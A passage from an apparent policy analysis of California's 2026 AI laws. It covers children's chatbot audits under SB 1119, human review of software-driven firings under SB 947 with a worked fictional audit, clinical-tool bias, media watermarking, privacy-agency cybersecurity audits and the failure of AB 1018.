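The April text would have given the Attorney General a role much like the one GovOps now has under AB 1405, but for only one industry. In July the Assembly privacy committee suggested aligning the audits with AB 1405 and SB 813. Lawmakers aligned them with AB 1405 but did not require the auditor to be an IVO, although an organization skilled at evaluating models would be well suited to testing for harmful outputs.

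The last amendments came on Friday, August 28, three days before the final vote. They also limited when families can sue, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. The article cites Politico's report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman had influenced the amendments.

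The most important change is the loss of the full reports. Under the earlier text, the auditor would have sent its report directly to the Attorney General, so the operator could not have softened the findings first. Parents and researchers could have read most of the report online.

### Support and opposition

OpenAI endorsed the bill on the day of the last amendments. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), lists independent audits among the provisions the company supports. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that users move to it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18.

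The letter calls memory "integral" to the teen product because it helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns. Under Adam's Law, memory between conversations is off by default for users under 16, except for information necessary for a child's safety. An auditor would need to check what ChatGPT remembers about a 14-year-old and whether each use of that information serves safety. For users aged 16 and 17, the last amendments allow memory by default if the operator has effective guardrails.

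Common Sense Media, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles school district also supported the bill. Some supporters wanted a stronger bill, but not always stricter audits. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy, for example, recommended audits every two years instead of every year.

Most objections to the audits came from industry. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), argued that there were too few qualified auditors. The coalition said that companies audited under the European Union's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on fees, and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. It also opposed letting the Attorney General write the audit rules or share reports with researchers. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, added that small companies could not afford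 the few auditors available.

The enacted law addresses many of these objections. Lawmakers doubled the interval between audits, removed the Attorney General's rulemaking power and researchers' access, and exempted smaller operators until 2032. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had wanted its members exempt from any new audit regulations, and AB 1405's separate route for accountants gives the society much of what it wanted.

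The amendments did not resolve the coalition's argument about standards. The coalition wrote that an audit needs clear criteria, and that even researchers who have spent their careers on the subject disagree about how technology affects children. This is a fair objection to asking an auditor whether a chatbot causes "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child", but a weak one to auditing the time limits, the ban on push notifications or the rule against selling children's data, because the law itself sets those criteria. The coalition went too far when it claimed that outside audits generally do not advance safety, since an auditor could catch a fault that the operator might not notice on its own, such as a timer that restarts on a second device.

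## Employment, health, transparency and privacy rules that auditors could check

A covered AI audit can concern any AI system control that a company needs to comply with state law, so auditors could work well beyond frontier models and children's chatbots. A warehouse that fires people on the advice of software needs such controls, as does a hospital whose software warns of infections. But none of the four sets of rules in this table requires a company to hire an outside auditor.

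| Field | Main duty | Who owes it | A control an auditor could test | Compulsory outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (SB 947) | Have a person check firings and discipline that depend mainly on software | Public and private employers | Human review before each firing | No |
| Health (SB 503) | Make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in clinical decision tools | Developers, and the hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use the tools | How a hospital decides which tools to monitor | No |
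| Transparency (AI Transparency Act) | Make AI-generated media identifiable | Large providers of generative AI, and large online platforms | A check for hidden marks before each release | No |
| Privacy (regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency) | Audit cybersecurity, assess privacy risks, and give people rights over automated decisions | Businesses above certain thresholds | Limits on which staff can read stored chatbot conversations | No, because a company's own auditors may do the cybersecurity audit |

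### Firing people on the advice of software

Starting July 1, 2027, SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. Such a system turns data into a score, classification or recommendation that helps or replaces a human decision-maker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other US state has such a ban. McNerney, who also wrote SB 813, introduced the bill after Newsom vetoed a similar one, SB 7, in 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

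The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) still allows an employer to rely *primarily* on the software if the employer directs a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

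The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice saying that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision. On request, it must describe the employee's data that the system used. These duties apply to employers of every size, including state and local government. A union contract can waive them if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management. Some federal aircraft and defense work is exempt.

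The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", and the complaint is fair for these two words. A manager who approves a list of names without opening a file has probably relied solely on the software. A manager who starts from the list but reads each person's attendance records has probably relied primarily on the software. If a manager had already decided to fire someone for fighting, and the software happened to recommend the same thing, the duty to corroborate probably doesn't arise.

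Employers have a good reason to document these differences. Once a worker or an official shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause that shifts this burden mentions a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from drafts that also covered companies cutting off workers' access to an app. The burden probably shifts for firings too, because the same sentence later mentions termination, though an employer might cite the phrase to argue that it doesn't.

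The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* show that earlier drafts would have let workers sue for damages and obtain 12 months of their own data. If each unreviewed firing counted as one violation, an employer with 100 of them would owe $50,000, possibly less than the cost of a thorough audit. The penalty alone gives few employers a reason to hire an auditor, though a large company that also fears lawsuits over unfair dismissal might think one worthwhile.

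### Did a person really review the firing?

A fictional warehouse company uses an AI system to score employees' productivity and recommend whom to fire. It hires an auditor to check its first year under SB 947. The auditor should start with the payroll list of everyone who left involuntarily, not with the log of human reviews.

Payroll records show 500 firings. The auditor matches names and dates with the system's output and finds that the software recommended 320 of those firings. The company reviewed 260 of the 320 under its SB 947 procedure. For the other 60, the company says managers had their own reasons and did not rely primarily on the software.

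The auditor reads all 60 files because a company can avoid the whole procedure by claiming that a manager decided independently. In 48, an incident report or written complaint predates the software's recommendation. In the other 12, the manager wrote down a reason only after the recommendation arrived, and the file contains no other evidence. Those 12 people probably should have had the review and notice that they didn't get.

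For the 260 reviewed firings, the auditor needs five records:

- the software's recommendation, with the time it appeared;
- the data behind it;
- a log of the files the reviewer opened;
- the reviewer's decision and notes;
- the termination letter and the written notice.

The times matter as much as the contents. If a supervisor told the employee about the firing at 10:00 a.m. and the reviewer approved it at 2:00 p.m., the review could not have affected the decision.

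The auditor examines the 20 fastest reviews, where problems are most likely, then picks 40 at random from the remaining 240. In nine of the fastest reviews and two of the random ones, the reviewer approved the firing within 20 seconds without opening a file. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how many of the 240 reviews were bad. Its rate of 5% suggests about 12, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be as high as 40.

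Logs can show that a reviewer opened a file, but not whether the reviewer thought about it. A reviewer who accepted all 130 recommendations he received may have been careless, or the software may have been right every time. To find out, the auditor could add a few fictional employees with obvious errors in their records, such as approved medical leave recorded as absences, and see whether he catches them. The company would have to make sure none of these cases led to a real dismissal. The auditor should also ask reviewers what happens when they disagree with the software and how many cases they handle, since someone who has to review 90 firings in an eight-hour day has about five minutes for each.

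The reviewer should check the work behind a score as well as the score itself. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a woman who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. A reviewer who saw only low scores might conclude that she was rude to patients, but listening to a few calls would probably correct that.

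Some poor reviews would still comply with SB 947. If a faulty scanner misses half the items an employee packs, the software could recommend firing the employee for working too slowly. SB 947 allows the reviewer to check that recommendation against the same scanner data, which would show the same low count. The auditor could recommend using a second source of evidence but could not call its absence a violation. SB 947 also doesn't set a minimum review time or require reviewers to have training.

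From 2029, a firm that sells this audit will normally have to join the AB 1405 registry, even though its client is a warehouse operator, not an AI developer. But SB 947 also covers systems derived from statistical modeling or data analytics, and some of these may not be AI under AB 1405. A program that adds up late arrivals by a fixed formula arguably doesn't "infer" anything, so an audit of the human review behind it might not require registration.

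### Bias in clinical tools

Newsom also signed SB 503, by state senator Akilah Weber Pierson, on September 30. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) covers AI systems that help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, but excludes tools for tasks such as booking appointments. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill adapts a federal regulation on discrimination in patient care tools and extends a similar duty to the companies that develop them.

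Developers and health care providers must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with a known or foreseeable risk of harming patients because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. Developers must also try to reduce that risk and give providers documents on the tool's training data, evaluation, intended uses and known risks. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must regularly monitor these tools and take proportionate steps against bias. The act sets no later start date, so its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

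The duties to document, monitor and reduce bias apply only to tools that someone has identified as risky, so an auditor should begin with a hospital's full list of clinical software and ask why the hospital didn't identify the other tools as risky. A hospital that looked only for tools with race among their inputs would miss a well-known kind of bias. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that didn't use race but predicted patients' health care costs as a stand-in for medical needs. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Changing the variable it predicted reduced the bias by more than 80%, according to a California State Senate fact sheet on SB 503.

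For a tool on the list, the auditor could check whether the hospital's monitoring works. Suppose a hospital uses AI to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Last year the tool gave a warning for 140 of the 200 white patients who developed sepsis (70%), but only 44 of the 80 Black patients who did (55%). The auditor would ask whether the hospital had calculated these rates, who saw them and what that person did. The gap alone wouldn't prove a violation, because the hospital may have noticed it and taken reasonable steps. But if nobody had compared the groups, the hospital would struggle to argue that its monitoring was adequate.

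An earlier version of SB 503 would have required independent audits with public results starting January 1, 2030, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The enacted law has no audit requirement and no penalty of its own, though the Attorney General might be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Complying with SB 503 is also no defense to a claim of unlawful discrimination, so a hospital could not defeat such a claim with a favorable audit report alone.

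### Marks on AI-generated media

The AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) originally applied to companies that make publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users. These companies must place hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation, and offer a free tool that detects the marks. A 2025 amendment extended the act to large online platforms and camera makers. Starting in 2028, camera users will be able to add hidden marks to their own recordings, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

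Lawmakers amended the act again in 2026. SB 1000 covers more providers and changes their duties, while AB 2713 changes how large platforms must detect data on a file's origin and let users inspect that data, according to Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) adds that the new laws prohibit deleting digital watermarks.

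An auditor could check a provider's release procedure by generating several hundred images through every route that customers use, including the website, the phone app and the API. Running the images through the company's own detector would reveal any route that omits the mark, and the auditor could then check whether staff had tested that route before release. For a platform, the auditor could upload marked files and check whether the marks survive compression and whether users can inspect the information.

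Judging whether the marks are durable enough is much harder. The 2024 act required them to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, "to the extent technically feasible". An auditor can report that a mark disappears when someone crops an image, but deciding whether a more durable one was feasible takes an expert in watermarking. The 2024 act did not require providers to hire such an expert or any auditor, and neither 2026 amendment appears to add that duty.

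### The privacy agency's audits

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. Its regulations on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026, but many of the requirements have later compliance deadlines.

A business must have an annual cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its annual revenue exceeds an inflation-adjusted threshold ($26.625 million in 2025 and 2026) and it handles the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. The deadline for the first audit depends on the business's revenue.

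| Annual revenue | First audit covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million in 2026 | 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 2028 | April 1, 2029 |
| Less than $50 million in 2028 | 2029 | April 1, 2030 |

These audits are compulsory, but a company may use its own staff as auditors if they are qualified, objective and independent of the cybersecurity program they assess. The report goes to the company's management. The agency receives a yearly certification that the company completed the audit, but usually not the auditor's findings.

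Companies write the risk assessments themselves and need one for any activity that poses a significant privacy risk, such as selling personal information or using automated technology for important decisions about people. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the deadline is December 31, 2027. A company must assess a new activity before it begins, so an auditor could compare the date of the assessment with the date the company began collecting the data.

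Businesses that already use technology to make automated decisions must comply with the rules on them from January 1, 2027. The rules apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement, for example on hiring, firing, lending or health care. The business must give people notice, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

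These regulations set a stricter test of human review than SB 947. A reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. SB 947 leaves the agency's rules in place for employers that the consumer privacy law covers. If the fictional warehouse company had given its reviews to junior clerks who could not overrule the software, a careful review might still satisfy SB 947's requirement to corroborate. Under the privacy rules, the same firing would count as a decision without human involvement, and the company would have to give the employee the additional rights. An auditor of a large employer should therefore check both how carefully reviewers work and whether they have the authority to change decisions.

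### Is a cybersecurity audit a covered AI audit?

If a retailer's AI assistant stores customers' conversations, the yearly cybersecurity audit will examine who can open them, whether the retailer encrypts them and whether it would notice a theft. The retailer needs these controls to comply with the agency's regulations. AB 1405 doesn't specify whether "state law" includes regulations. It probably does, because the bill requires auditors to list the "California laws or regulations" under which they conduct covered AI audits.

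It is harder to tell whether the controls are "implemented for an AI system or model". A rule that every employee must log in with a password and a code sent to a phone protects the whole company, including the AI assistant only incidentally. A restriction on reading the assistant's conversations fits the definition much better. If one such control made the entire audit a covered AI audit, nearly every cybersecurity auditor in California would soon need to register, because most large companies will have AI somewhere on their networks. It seems more sensible to apply the definition only to the part of the audit that deals with AI controls.

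But even that part is probably exempt under section 11549.86(a), which keeps AB 1405 from affecting audits that earlier rules require. The clause covers regulations as well as statutes, according to CalMatters' text, and the privacy regulations took effect a year before AB 1405. The clause refers to when the *statute or regulation* becomes operative, not to each company's deadline. A supporter of registration would therefore have only a weak argument that the audit requirement becomes operative when it first applies to a particular company, which is 2029 for the smallest ones.

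The exemption also avoids a conflict, because a literal reading of AB 1405 would bar a company's internal auditors from work that the privacy agency expressly permits.

The exemption covers only the required audit. If the retailer asked the same outside firm to check its human reviews under SB 947, the firm would normally have to register, because no earlier rule requires that work. The firm could write a separate report on each job to show which work is exempt.

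### What happened to AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would have created far more work for outside auditors. It covered automated systems that make or influence important decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance and health care. An earlier version required yearly performance assessments and third-party audits, according to LegiPlex.

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 in September 2025 to allow more talks with interested groups and the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). Bloomberg Government blamed the tech industry in the headline of *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file, where it stayed for 11 months.

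When senators revived the bill on August 21, 2026, they also narrowed it. The Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) lists performance evaluations and impact assessments among the previous version's requirements. The digest of the August 28 text in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) does not mention performance evaluations, impact assessments or audits. Developers would have had to give instructions to the organizations that used their systems, and those organizations would have had to explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal. An auditor could have tested the appeals procedure, but the bill would not have required anyone to hire one.

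The bill reached third reading, the stage before a final Senate vote, on August 30. Bill trackers give conflicting accounts of what followed. GovBuddy's page, last updated on September 1, lists the bill as still awaiting a vote. CalMatters' *AB 1018* lists it as "In Progress" and gives its 2025 move to the inactive file as the latest action. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead because the Senate did not pass it by the deadline.

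The hospital association is right. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026), an official record that includes Senate votes on Assembly bills, covers August 31 and September 1. It lists AB 1099 immediately after AB 982, with no entry for AB 1018. The Senate therefore never held a final vote, and the bill died when the two-year session ended. To revive the proposal, Bauer-Kahan or another lawmaker would have to introduce a new bill, and restore the audit clause if the aim is to make companies hire auditors.
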